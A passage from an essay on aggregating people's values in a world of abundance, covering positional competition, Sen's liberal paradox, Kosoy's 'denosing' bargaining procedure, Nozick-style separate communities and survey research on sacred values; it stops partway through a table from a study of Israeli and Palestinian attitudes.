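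Such a truce can be a Pareto improvement when people care only about their rank. *Cardinal Sins?* shows that when they also care about the size of the gap, the consumption levels that maximise total welfare can leave the rich worse off than they were in the free-for-all. A planner who imposed those levels would be deciding that the gains of people lower down outweigh the losses of those at the top, which again requires an aggregation rule.

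A tax would work in much the same way. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, Frank models it on the charges that some governments impose on polluters. The tax reduces spending on the contest without changing who wins, and the revenue can pay for less positional goods such as medical research. Abundance weakens this argument, though. Frank objects that money spent on larger houses could have gone to something more useful, but in a world with plenty of everything, the contest would crowd out less. The tax could also discourage useful rivalry, such as competition between scientists to be first with a cure.

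Frank suggests that some economists may reject the whole approach for the same reason they would give no weight to sadists' preferences. He answers that taxing pollution doesn't endorse it, and that much of the race has little to do with envy. That is a reasonable defence of the tax, but anyone looking for Pareto improvements still has to decide whether to count the pain of seeing a rival catch up. If it counts, a great many improvements in poor people's lives would not be Pareto improvements.

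It might be better to give people more kinds of status to compete for. The best gardener in a town and the best chess player can each feel on top, and people compare themselves mostly with those nearby. Frank thinks workers already trade pay for rank among their colleagues. Within a firm, pay usually varies less than productivity, so the best workers in effect give up some pay to be at the top, while the others are paid extra to rank below them. But such trades require people who will accept a lower rank in return for payment. When everyone is rich, it will be harder to pay people enough to accept one, unless artificial subordinates fill the lower ranks.

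People must also disagree about which ladders matter. Imas and Madarász's buyers got nothing extra from having a print that others wanted less than they did, and being first at something nobody else wants to do may be just as unsatisfying. Many people would probably be content to rank high in a small field that they and their friends care about. But a general who wants to command the strongest army in the world won't be satisfied by winning a chess title instead.

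## What if people care how others live?

Some people want their neighbours to pray, or to give up gambling. These are nosy preferences, meaning preferences about how other people live, apart from any effect on one's own life. They differ from the wish for status, because a devout man who wants his neighbour to pray isn't trying to outdo him. But like the wish for status, his preference isn't satisfied by greater wealth, because his neighbour can still choose not to pray even if both become a thousand times richer.

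Nosy preferences also weaken the main appeal of Pareto improvements, which is that nobody objects to them. Amartya Sen (1970) proved that following unanimous preferences can conflict with even a tiny amount of personal freedom.

### One book, two readers

Sen thought society should leave some matters entirely to the person concerned. He wrote that you should be free to sleep on your back or your belly, even if most people are "nosey enough" to have a view. He looked for a rule that would work whatever preferences people had. It should rank one outcome above another if everyone preferred it, and it should let at least two people each decide at least one private matter. No rule can do all this and always identify a best outcome. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) notes that this result needs fewer conditions than Arrow's theorem, because the rule doesn't have to decide between two options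 based only on how people rank those two.

Sen's example has two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of D. H. Lawrence's novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather read the book himself than have Lewd enjoy it, because he thinks his own reading it is less dangerous. Lewd would like to read it, but he would like Prude's discomfort even more. *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes G. A. Cohen's summary that Lewd wants to corrupt Prude more than he wants to enjoy his own corruption.

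In the choice between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, only Lewd's reading is at stake, so his preference should decide, and he reads it. In the choice between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, Prude's preference should decide, and nobody reads it. A rule that respects both men's freedom therefore ranks Lewd reading above nobody reading, and nobody reading above Prude reading. But both men prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading, so a rule that also respects unanimity must rank Prude reading above Lewd reading. The ranking is then circular, and whichever outcome a judge picks, another ranks higher.

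Printing more copies doesn't help. If each man has his own copy, a fourth outcome becomes possible, in which both read it. Suppose Lewd likes this best and Prude likes it least. The circle among the other three outcomes remains. If each man does as he pleases, Lewd reads and Prude doesn't, although both would prefer the reverse. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between Drexler's two great powers. Abundance even removes one remedy, because Prude can keep a single copy from Lewd, but not every copy of a book that machines print for next to nothing.

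Perhaps Prude could pay Lewd not to read, but general growth doesn't make that easier. With logarithmic utility, if Lewd needs a tenth more wealth to make up for losing the book today, he will still need a tenth more when he is a thousand times richer. Prude will still be willing to give up the same fraction of his own wealth. And if Lewd already has all the goods he can use, no payment in goods will persuade him.

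### Rights that people can trade

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed letting people give up their rights by agreement. Prude could then promise to read the book if Lewd promised not to. Both would get an outcome they preferred, and neither would lose a right against his will. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, defends this solution. He cites several writers who think Sen's version of liberalism leaves out the freedom to make contracts, which they consider central to liberalism.

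One of Sen's several replies was practical. Lewd can't be sure that Prude will read the book once he has it. Chang answers that this shows only that the deal is hard to carry out, not that it would be bad. Chang's point is fair as philosophy, but the practical problem matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to live under such deals. To enforce this one, somebody would have to watch what two men read in private. A superintelligence could probably do that easily, but many liberals would find the surveillance worse than the breach of contract.

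Sen also complained that whenever private rights and unanimity conflict in Gibbard's system, the rights always give way. Chang replies that a right gives way only when its holder wants it to. Prude would hate to read the book, but he would hate it more if Lewd read it, and overruling him would mean telling him which of his own feelings should come first. Sen also pointed out that a man who believes in minding his own business might refuse the trade even if it would make him happier. Chang accepts this but thinks such a refusal shows that the preference wasn't unanimous.

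I find Chang more persuasive here only for two willing people.

Deals are much harder to strike when millions of people disapprove of what millions of others do. Trade also does little for a devout majority if the people they disapprove of want nothing from them. According to Chang, other critics showed that people could cheat in Gibbard's system and would often struggle to know when to give up a right.

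### Rights as limits

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick wanted society to put rights first. People exercise their rights as they choose, which fixes some features of the world, and society then chooses collectively only among the possibilities that remain. Lewd therefore reads the book and Prude doesn't, without anyone ranking those outcomes on society's behalf.

This removes the circle, but it sometimes keeps an outcome that everyone likes less than another. It also shifts the argument to which rights belong on the list. Ben might say that building a temple on his own land is a private matter, while Ana says the hill is sacred to the whole island. Nozick's approach requires settling this question before anyone can exercise a right, and people with different values will give different answers.

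Saari and Petron (2019) read Sen's circles differently, as showing where one person's choice causes serious difficulty for others. One of their solutions lets people decide a matter only if their choice doesn't place a heavy burden on anyone else. This works well in the case of a man who plays the drums at night. But if disgust counts as a burden, people who are horrified enough by their neighbours' private lives could take away their neighbours' right to choose.

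### Leaving nosy preferences out

Another approach is to ignore nosy preferences when adding up what people want. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern the goods and opportunities a person gets himself, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. In his example, a white applicant might favour a law school that excludes black students because it improves his own chances, or because he despises them. Dworkin argued that external preferences should not count, because otherwise a person's prospects would depend on how much others respected his way of life.

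The economist John Harsanyi reached a similar view. He based morality on general goodwill towards other people and argued that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else out of malice. He therefore gave no moral weight to sadism, envy and resentment. On this view, the pain of seeing a rival catch up would not stop a change from counting as a Pareto improvement.

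There is a strong case for leaving some preferences out of the count. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that merely knowing a small minority was there upset them. Adding up everyone's utility might then favour removing the minority. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, replied that nobody's hatred is really that intense. Chang answers that it needn't be if there are enough bigots. If removal takes 1,000 points of utility from a victim and gives each bigot a hundredth of a point, it raises the total once there are a little over 100,000 bigots per victim.

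Preference utilitarianism, which tries to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible whatever they are, has the same problem. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sees the appeal of a view that doesn't impose its own values on anyone, but thinks it fails, above all because of sadists. Suppose sadists all over the universe want somebody to suffer in a patch of desert that none of them will ever see. If there are enough of them, the view requires the suffering. It would be easy to exclude the sadists, but in a table of utilities they look just like a crowd of harmless collectors who want the desert filled with paperclips, against the wishes of one conservationist. Anyone who excludes the sadists but not the collectors is judging what people want as well as how much they want it.

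Excluding external preferences has drawbacks too. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that it undercounts the people who hold them. Dworkin's rule also excludes much that most people admire, such as a wish for strangers to be well fed or a belief in equality. Chang notes that Dworkin would even ignore the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling, so a planner would have a reason to discourage recycling. Chang would rather let people's moral views count fully when they choose how to live themselves, but not as reasons to force others.

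Counting only personal preferences also conflicts with unanimity, because Lewd gets the book although both men would prefer Prude to read it. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that any standard based on anything besides people's overall utility will sometimes make everyone worse off. Chang puts unanimity first. His rule ignores nosy preferences unless everyone, with those preferences included, would prefer a different outcome. He admits that such rules break some of the technical conditions theorists impose, but considers those conditions too strict.

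### Bargaining twice

In a 2021 online discussion, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, suggested a bargaining procedure with a similar structure. Kosoy imagined that everyone alive when superintelligence arrives would bargain over what it should do, and that everyone would die if they failed to agree. Under ordinary Nash bargaining, a notorious person whom millions want to see suffer would do better than dying, but perhaps not by much.

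Kosoy's remedy, "denosing", starts by describing a possible world in three parts: the experiences of one person i (xᵢ), the experiences of all the other parties (x₋ᵢ), and everything that nobody observes directly (y). The person's utility is u(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y). The procedure then has four steps.

1. Replace each person's utility with the highest value that u(xᵢ, x′, y) can take as x′ ranges over all possible experiences of the others. In other words, score each world as if everyone else's experiences were already ideal by that person's lights.
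2. Bargain using these altered utilities, with everyone dying as the disagreement point.
3. Work out how much real utility each person would get from the result.
4. Bargain again using the real utilities, with those amounts as the new disagreement point.

In the first bargain, nobody has any reason to use influence on how others live, because the bargain uses altered utilities in which that wish counts as already granted. The second bargain takes nosy preferences into account again, but allows only changes that leave nobody worse off than the first result. For example, if Ben hates something in Ana's way of life that she hardly cares about, and Ana hates something in Ben's that he hardly cares about, they can both give those things up.

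Suppose there are ten people, nine of them pious. Each of the nine gets 10 points from their own life and 8 more if the tenth person is pious too. The tenth gets 10 points from a secular life and 0 from a pious one. If they fail to agree, everyone gets 0. They can agree on a lottery in which the tenth becomes pious with probability p. Nash bargaining maximises the product of everyone's expected gains, (10 + 8p)⁹ × 10(1 − p), which is largest when p = 0.775. The tenth person has only a 22.5% chance of living as he wants.

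With denosing, each pious person's altered utility is 18 whatever the tenth person does. Only the tenth's own utility still depends on p, so the first bargain sets p at 0. Everyone then has 10 points of real utility. The second bargain can't change this, because any chance of a pious life would leave the tenth worse off.

| Procedure | Chance that the tenth is pious | Points for each of the nine | Points for the tenth |
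|---|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining | 0.775 | 16.2 | 2.25 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.31 | 12.5 | 6.9 |
| Nash bargaining, if agreement also brings everyone 3 points of wealth | 1 | 21 | 3 |
| Denosing | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Denosing, with the same wealth | 0 | 13 | 13 |

The third row weakens the hope that abundance makes people more tolerant. When wealth depends on agreement, the tenth person has more to lose by refusing, so he gives up more in other ways under Nash bargaining. Here 3 points of wealth are enough to make him pious for certain. If the fallback let everyone live as they please, with 10 points each, but the 3 points of wealth still depended on agreement, Nash bargaining would still make him pious with probability 0.23. Denosing avoids this because the first bargain secures both his wealth and his way of life before anyone can use one to bargain for the other. The nine could still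 pay him to become pious in the second bargain, but only if he preferred the payment to his secular life.

Larger majorities make ordinary Nash bargaining harsher on the dissenter. With 99 pious people instead of nine, the chance that he must be pious rises to about 0.98. Even if each of them values his piety at only 1 point, he must be pious with probability 0.89, whereas a majority of nine would leave him alone. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which Kosoy thought would treat unpopular people better than Nash bargaining, the size of the majority makes no difference.

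### Where denosing runs into trouble

One participant in the discussion raised the case of someone who wants to experience another person's suffering from the inside. Suppose Ivan wants an experience that contains a perfect copy of Judith in pain. The procedure can't treat Judith's experiences as separate from his, because his would include a copy of hers. If Ivan gets his wish in the first bargain, that outcome becomes the starting point for the second, and Judith can't change it unless he agrees. If the copy counts as Judith and gets what she wants, Ivan may end up with an experience he finds horrible.

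Kosoy hoped that a more advanced version could forbid running other people's minds, so that Ivan's wish would count as satisfied regardless of what he saw. The critic replied that Ivan could describe his target indirectly by asking for strong evidence that the sufferer really was Judith. Kosoy was cautiously optimistic about finding the necessary mathematics but had not yet done so.

The procedure doesn't remove preferences about things that nobody observes, and these cause a different problem. Someone who would sacrifice everything for a world without suffering might reject every bargain that the others could accept. Kosoy suggested a stronger form of denosing that would ignore such preferences too. But it can't apply to everyone, since nothing would then determine the unobserved part of the world. Somebody has to choose whom it applies to, and the critic worried that this might exclude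 the views of altruists with reasonable fears about future suffering.

The parties also have reason to lie. A person can gain by claiming that a tolerable outcome would be worse than death, because that rules the outcome out. Kosoy proposed giving everyone an AI lawyer to bargain on their behalf, but another participant pointed out that the lawyers would have the same reason to lie as their clients. If enough of them lied, the bargain could fail. Kosoy agreed that the lawyers weren't a satisfactory solution and suggested lie detection, or learning people's values from their behavior before they had a reason to mislead anyone.

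### How many people disapprove?

Moral disapproval of other people's private lives is very common. For *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026), Pew Research Center asked more than 30,000 people about nine kinds of behaviour. In ten countries a majority called gambling morally wrong, including 89 percent of Indonesians and 71 percent of Italians, while in ten others a majority thought it acceptable or not a moral issue. Views of homosexuality varied even more, with 5 percent of adults in Germany and Sweden considering it morally wrong, compared with 39 percent in the United States, 93 percent in Indonesia and 96 percent in Nigeria.

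Extramarital affairs drew the most disapproval. The median across the 25 countries was 77 percent of adults, according to Catholic World Report's *Pew report examines how people rate fellow citizens’ morals*, and at least half disapproved in every country. But an affair can hurt a spouse, so disapproving of it isn't purely nosy.

These attitudes can change within a few years. National Catholic Reporter reports that disapproval has generally fallen since Pew first asked these questions in 2013. In Kenya, the share of people who object to divorce dropped from 59 to 30 percent, although in India it rose by 12 percentage points.

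The survey is much less informative about how strongly people feel. Someone who calls a practice wrong may have no wish to stop it. Many people who think gambling is immoral would probably not give up a week's pay to prevent a stranger from playing cards. However, the bargaining example shows that weak feelings can matter if enough people share them. Suppose 24 out of 25 people disapprove of how the other one lives, which matches the Nigerian figure of 96 percent. If everyone gets 10 points from their own life and nothing if bargaining fails, Nash bargaining starts to restrict the dissenter once his conformity is worth more than 0.42 points to each of the others, or about 4 percent of what they get from their own lives.

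### When there is a victim

People sometimes care how others live because they want to protect a victim, not because they are nosy. Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preferences" for preferences about what people do within a space that is properly their own. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend their money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their back gardens. Their neighbours may think this a waste, but a liberal society would leave them alone. It would intervene if a parent tortured a child in the living room with the blinds drawn because, as Carlsmith explains, society may cross one person's boundary to stop that person from violating someone else's.

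One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine that everyone who disapproves has disappeared. Without the nine pious people, the tenth person's secular life would make nobody worse off, but the tortured child would still be in pain even if nobody were left to object. Someone who objects to the torture is speaking up for the child's interests, so leaving that objection out would mean ignoring the child.

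This test works only if people agree about who can be a victim, and on abortion they don't. In the Latin American and African countries that Pew surveyed, half or more of adults call it morally unacceptable, while large majorities in most of the European countries think it acceptable or not a moral issue. People who believe that a fetus has the moral standing of a child see a victim, while others see meddling in a woman's private decision. A rule that excludes nosy preferences can't settle their dispute, because they disagree about whether the preference for stopping abortions is nosy. The same goes for factory farming if people disagree about how much a hen's suffering matters. Some religious believers would add that the tenth person is himself a victim, because his way of life endangers his soul. John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is never sufficient reason to force him, but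 these believers may not accept that principle.

Denosing sets aside wishes about the experiences of other parties to the bargain, since those parties can bargain for themselves. Animals and any people whom superintelligence later creates are not parties. Their experiences seem to belong with the things that nobody observes directly, so a wish to protect them would still count in the first bargain. But that wish would carry only as much weight as the people who held it, and the victims would have no influence of their own. Kosoy accepted that someone with a private utopia might fill it with low-status people to lord over, and called this bad but better than extinction.

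Abundance could make this problem larger. Carlsmith expects people will be able to create suffering digital minds on a personal computer, and he thinks owning the computer wouldn't entitle them to do this, just as owning a house doesn't entitle anyone to abuse a child in it. A cruel owner with a thousand times more computing power could harm a thousand times as many minds, and stopping him would require someone to inspect what he regards as his own property.

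## Could people who disagree live in separate worlds?

If two people can't stand each other's way of life, one of them can move away. A rich enough civilisation could give every group, or even every person, a separate place to live by their own values. This is probably the most practical way to use wealth to keep peace between people who disagree. But separate communities would still need some common rules, if only to stop them invading one another, and someone would have to decide what those rules are.

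### Nozick's framework

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, starts from a thought experiment in which you can create any world, including its people, by imagining it. The people you create can do the same, and will leave if they can imagine a better world that would last. But you could imagine people whose greatest wish was to be your slaves, and they would never leave. Nozick therefore rules out any world whose creator knows that its inhabitants will want to live there more than anything else, or will do whatever a particular person says.

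On Earth, communities take the place of imagined worlds. Anyone may found one and try to attract members. A community may restrict what its members read or regulate their sex lives. One that shares all property equally may require members to give up their own or leave. A central authority stops communities from seizing each other's people or property, settles disputes between them and protects everyone's right to leave. Nozick doesn't say how people should choose this authority or keep it under control. He also admits that leaving could be complicated. A member might owe the community for his education or want to escape a punishment, and somebody must decide what he may take with him.

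The framework suits people who want to live by their own ideals or persuade others to share them, but not those Nozick calls imperialistic utopians, who want to force everyone into one kind of community.

### An archipelago

*Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a similar system in more detail. Alexander starts from a weakness in the liberal principle that people may do as they like unless they harm others. If only violence and theft count as harm, a government can't restrict tobacco advertising. If damage to the moral fabric of society counts too, everyone can again demand a ban on whatever they dislike.

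He therefore imagines that a wizard reveals a chain of uninhabited islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians settle one island. People who want to lose weight settle another, where nobody may leave open boxes of doughnuts around. The wizard sets up a common government, UniGov, and each colony contributes to its army. UniGov forbids war, stops pollution that harms other islands, and prevents anyone from sending a community media it doesn't want. Anyone who asks to leave gets a free flight out, and UniGov destroys any city that tries to stop them. It may also tax people who use an island's expensive schools and then move away to avoid paying for them.

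This doesn't entirely avoid the argument about harm, because UniGov has to decide what counts as one colony harming another. A colony can keep out its neighbours' films, but if it complained that the neighbours' way of life was corrupting its young people just by example, UniGov would have to rule on the complaint.

### A universe for each person

In the 2021 discussion that produced denosing, Kosoy went further and suggested a private utopia for every person. Each would be as isolated as its owner wished, the AI could create any number of people to live in it, and owners who agreed with one another could share. Kosoy offered this as a lower bound on how well a reasonable way of combining people's values should do. The common rules would come from Kosoy's bargain and would forbid anyone to simulate another party to the bargain without consent. Owners would have little reason to leave a place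 designed around their wishes, but the proposal doesn't guarantee that the people created inside could leave.

In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) presents a similar idea as a way to avoid value aggregation altogether. Each person would live in a simulation that kept adapting to their wishes, while a superintelligence ran the physical world. People could share a universe if they accepted a less exact fit to their own wishes, and they would have a "divorce" option. Yampolskiy argues that this would be better for everyone except those who want other people's wishes to be less well satisfied. That exception includes not just sadists but also the nine pious people in Kosoy's bargain, who wanted the tenth to give up the secular life he preferred. The superintelligence would also have to decide how much computing power each universe got, so the dispute over shares would remain.

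### What abundance pays for

Alexander doubts that his archipelago is practical today, partly because there is no vast frontier of unsettled land. Superintelligence could create such a frontier in space or in simulations. Yampolskiy cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the energy in our supercluster of galaxies could power trillions of simulated universes, more than a hundred for every person now alive.

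Abundance would also make it cheaper to move, and AI could help people find a community that suited them. Nozick's argument treats people's willingness to stay in a community as a sign that it is good for them. The philosopher Ralf Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that staying proves this only if nobody is forcing them to stay and moving costs nothing. If leaving were easier, staying would therefore be stronger evidence that a community is good for its members.

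Money isn't the only thing that keeps people from moving, though. Alexander notes that Americans can easily move between fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, yet few move for political reasons. Their friends, families, jobs and property keep them where they are. Abundance could replace their jobs and property, but not their friends and families. Nozick recognised that "if you don't like it here, leave" is a much weaker answer than "don't join" when someone has spent most of their life in a community and it then changes. He suggested that people could join under contracts that promised compensation for such changes, but that compensation will be worth less to them when everyone is already rich.

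Easy defence is less certain than plentiful land. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes lists reasons why some people doubt that boundaries will last. One is that boundaries may be secure only while technology is immature. For example, it might be much easier to build tiny robots that cross boundaries than to build defences against them. Byrnes takes no firm position on this. But if attack turns out to be easier than defence, the central authority would have to inspect what every community was building, which would leave communities with much less privacy.

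### Leaving when nobody needs you

Abundance could also weaken the right to leave, which protects people partly because communities fear losing them. In Nozick's thought experiment, communities bid for members as firms bid for workers, so each person receives as much as they contribute. Alexander expects oppressive communities to become less oppressive once their factories run short of workers. *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children*, a post on a libertarian blog, makes a similar argument about education. An isolated community has to earn money for things like medical care, so it must teach its children skills that outsiders will pay for, and dealing with outsiders will bring in news of the wider world.

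All three arguments assume that communities depend on human work. If machines did the work, a tyrannical community could lose half its members or leave its children ignorant without becoming poorer. Leaders who wanted followers for their own sake would still mind losing them, but the right to leave would do less to protect the people who stayed.

### Children

Alexander considers a couple in the conservative Christian colony whose daughter turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. UniGov will fly her out as soon as she asks. A younger child might not know she can leave, or might believe leaving is wicked, so UniGov enforces strict laws on how parents raise children and sends a teacher to every community to describe the other communities and explain how to leave. Alexander admits this isn't a perfect solution. The parents may have moved to the island to keep their children away from such lessons,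 and UniGov stops anyone else from sending them information they don't want.

Nozick saw the same conflict. He thought children must somehow learn about the alternatives, but noted that a community might not want its young people to know about a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away, and he left the problem unsolved. *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* opposes a compulsory curriculum and would instead let people who received a poor education sue their parents or community leaders as adults. That would avoid a school inspectorate, but the courts would still need a standard of adequate education. People raised never to question their community also seem unlikely to sue it.

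Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay, tailcalled, explains why a general rule about boundaries doesn't help. A child may object to school and vaccination as well as to sexual abuse. We distinguish these cases by asking which ones harm the child, and people disagree about what harms children. The dispute that separation was supposed to avoid therefore comes back whenever a community has children.

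### People made to order

Two neighbours can't both outrank each other, but each could have the highest status in a private world if an AI created everyone else in it. When another participant asked about Kosoy's own utopia, Kosoy's answer included high status and an especially important role in events.

Whether this harms anyone depends on whether the other inhabitants have experiences. Yampolskiy suggests that they could be philosophical zombies, which behave like people but experience nothing. An owner could dominate zombies without hurting anyone, though their admiration might not be very satisfying. If the inhabitants do have experiences, the owner's high rank could harm them.

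Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had started the discussion, raised the worry about owners lording it over low-status people. Kosoy gave two reasons for leaving created people out of the bargain: an AI can reliably identify only people who already exist, and only their agreement is needed to launch it. Existing people could still ask for good treatment of future minds as part of the bargain. These reasons explain why the bargain would be feasible, but they don't give a created servant any reason to accept it.

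Nozick's ban on willing slaves would protect such a servant better, but he meant it as a condition on a thought experiment. He expected to add further exclusions whenever someone found another way round it. The ban would be hard to apply as a law, because somebody would have to decide when designing a person's wishes becomes exploitation. Read strictly, it might forbid an owner to create a mind whose greatest wish is to live in a particular garden, even if the mind would be happy there and free to leave.

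Protecting created minds also brings back the problem of mass copying. The commenter tailcalled warns that someone could make huge numbers of copies of the simplest being that qualified for protection, so the common rules would have to limit who may create minds as well as how owners treat them.

Dai also asked what would happen if a large group wanted to simulate a hated person to punish him, and only he and a few others objected. The bargain might then protect everyone except him. Kosoy's answer was denosing, which makes this outcome less likely but protects only parties to the bargain. An owner could create a new person with the hated person's face and name, and memories of a similar life. If the rules didn't count that person as a copy, the owner wouldn't need anyone's consent, and the new person would suffer just as much.

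### People who never want to leave

A right to leave does little to protect someone who has signed it away. Nozick believed that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. If everyone did so, he wrote, the voluntary framework would stop working until the next generation came of age. New generations would therefore limit the harm, but less so if people lived for thousands of years and had few children.

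Persuasion is harder to regulate than contracts. Alexander's UniGov punishes any coercion to make someone stay, but a community with superintelligent advisers might not need coercion to keep its members. Dai suspects that people often adopt moral views to gain status within their group. If so, people who ask an AI to make them more moral may partly want fewer doubts about what they already believe. If the AI removed those doubts, it would be doing as they asked, and they might never again consider leaving.

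Kosoy replied that people's real values are largely genetic and don't change, and that an AI that spoiled someone's thinking would be failing that person even if no one else existed. The second point is right, but it doesn't explain what the AI should do when the person wants their doubts removed. In a later comment, Dai wrote that solving such problems seems to require an account of good reflection convincing enough for everyone to accept. Without one, the common rules would have to draw a contested line between persuading people and trapping them.

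Yampolskiy's design makes leaving even harder in one respect. He thinks users should probably forget that they are in a simulation, so that they don't come to feel that nothing around them is real, but then they can't ask to leave because they don't know there is anything outside.

### Places that people share

More land doesn't help when two communities want the same piece of it. Nozick discussed a related problem when he asked what a small community may forbid. In a large nation, people may be unhappy knowing that others live differently, but they rarely have to see it, and it violates none of their rights. In a small community they can't avoid seeing it, and Nozick thought that if the members own the land jointly, they could set rules for everyone on it.

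Nozick then asked whether most of the people in a village with public streets could ban nudity there, stop mixed-race couples from holding hands, or make everyone wear a badge to show that they had given to the poor. He wrote that he couldn't see his way through these questions, and he left them unanswered. The same questions arise for anything that many communities can see or use. If one community wanted to mine the Moon away and another wanted to keep looking at it, giving each its own planet wouldn't settle what should happen to the Moon. It would be even harder to settle a dispute between two faiths that each wanted the same holy site for themselves.

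### The rules nobody can leave

Kosoy's case for private utopias relies on people caring little about what happens far away. Kosoy would rather put up with distant things that seem wrong than live under other people's control, and many people would probably agree. But weak disapproval adds up, as the earlier bargaining example showed. If 999 people in every thousand disapprove of how the remaining person lives, the same calculation leads to restrictions on the dissenters once their conformity is worth more to each member of the majority than about a thousandth of what that member gets from their own life. Distance might not weaken everyone's disapproval below that level, so dissenters would need a right to be left alone, or a procedure such as denosing that has the same effect.

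With that protection in place, separation removes a large part of the aggregation problem. Nobody has to find one answer for everyone about worship, diet, work or what adults may read. But the common rules still have to settle who counts as a person with a right to leave, what children must learn, which harms cross a border and how much each community gets. There are fewer of these questions, but someone who dislikes the answers can't escape them by moving to another island, because UniGov governs all the islands.

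Some people would also consider the arrangement a terrible waste. Dai guessed that a universe of private utopias would lie about midway between extinction and the best possible future on a logarithmic scale. If extinction is worth 1 point and the best future 10^20, midway is 10^10, or one ten-billionth of the best. To a utilitarian with linear values, that is almost nothing. Kosoy answered that hardly anyone is a utilitarian, and that an arrangement is acceptable if it is much better than extinction and not worth starting a war to improve. This seems the right test for keeping the peace, provided that the people for whom the arrangement fails it are too few or too weak to fight.

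Dai's deeper worry was that people would decide too early. Dai is unsure which values are right and would rather keep the universe's resources available until people have thought for much longer. Carlsmith, in the comments on his essay, replied to a similar argument about sharing power with AI systems. He said the same reasoning would allow the programmers of a superintelligence to keep all the power for themselves first and decide later whether to share it. Dai answered that nobody else would trust them to do so, and that the attempt would invite conflict.

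An early division is therefore easier to agree on, but it may last forever. One participant in the 2021 discussion imagined a case in which 90 percent of people wanted to give future generations a say in later bargains, while 10 percent would agree only if they kept their power. Kosoy replied that the 10 percent would keep roughly a tenth of the power permanently, and thought this was acceptable in exchange for their consent.

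## Can sacred values be satisfied or bought?

Separate worlds don't help Ben if his faith requires a temple on one particular hill and Ana's requires the same hill to stay bare. Even in a rich world, one may not be able to pay the other to give way, because their claims to the hill may be sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or other material goods. Sacred values needn't be religious, since people can feel this way about racial equality or a child's life. Experiments suggest that offering people money to compromise on a sacred value often fails and can make them angrier, although many of their refusals are less absolute than they sound.

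### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a taboo trade-off as weighing a sacred value against a secular one, such as a life against a sum of money. In a tragic trade-off, both values are sacred, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. They argue that taboo trade-offs cause outrage because some commitments consist partly in refusing to make the comparison, so that "to compare is to destroy". A woman who works out how much she would charge to betray a friend has already failed as a friend, even if she never takes the money.

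They tested this on 228 people with a story about Robert, a hospital manager who must decide whether five-year-old Johnny gets a new liver. In the taboo version, the operation would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, there is only one liver, and another boy who is just as ill also needs it. Some people read that Robert decided quickly, and others read that he agonised over it. The table shows their average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

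| What Robert did | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny instead of keeping the money | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Kept the money for the hospital | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Saved Johnny instead of the other boy | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Saved the other boy | 4.3 | 3.3 |

Johnny survives in both columns of the first row, but readers thought worse of Robert when he hesitated over the money. They thought better of him for hesitating when he had to choose between two children.

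This is awkward for anyone who negotiates for a group, because even considering an offer can look like betrayal. *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post about Tetlock's research, describes a similar effect in politics. The more fully a politician acknowledged how hard the abortion question is, the less their own side trusted them, and the other side gave them little credit.

The post also reports a survey that comes close to testing what abundance would do. Ninety percent of respondents opposed markets in human organs and in adoptions. They mainly objected that the rich would get the organs and babies and that the poor would sell out of desperation. Tetlock then asked whether they would still object if everyone had a high guaranteed income, the poor had vouchers and every other method had failed. Sixty percent still did. On these figures, removing poverty would win over about a third of the opponents.

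Groups also differ in what they regard as taboo. Tetlock and colleagues asked students from campus political groups about buying and selling votes, organs, adoption rights and similar things. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, while libertarians were hardly bothered. A negotiator could therefore make an offer that seems generous without realising that it insults the other side.

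### Paying people to give up land

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports surveys of people with a real stake in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict: 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises in the study, but only some said that no benefit to their people could ever justify one. These "moral absolutists" made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and roughly 80 percent of the refugees.

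Each person judged a hypothetical peace deal. A random third saw only the compromise, another third saw it with a material benefit added, and the rest saw it with a symbolic concession from the other side. The study used six deals, including these four.

| Who judged it | Compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99 percent of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
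| Settlers | Israel recognises the refugees' right of return as legitimate but takes none in | Israelis live in peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
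| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

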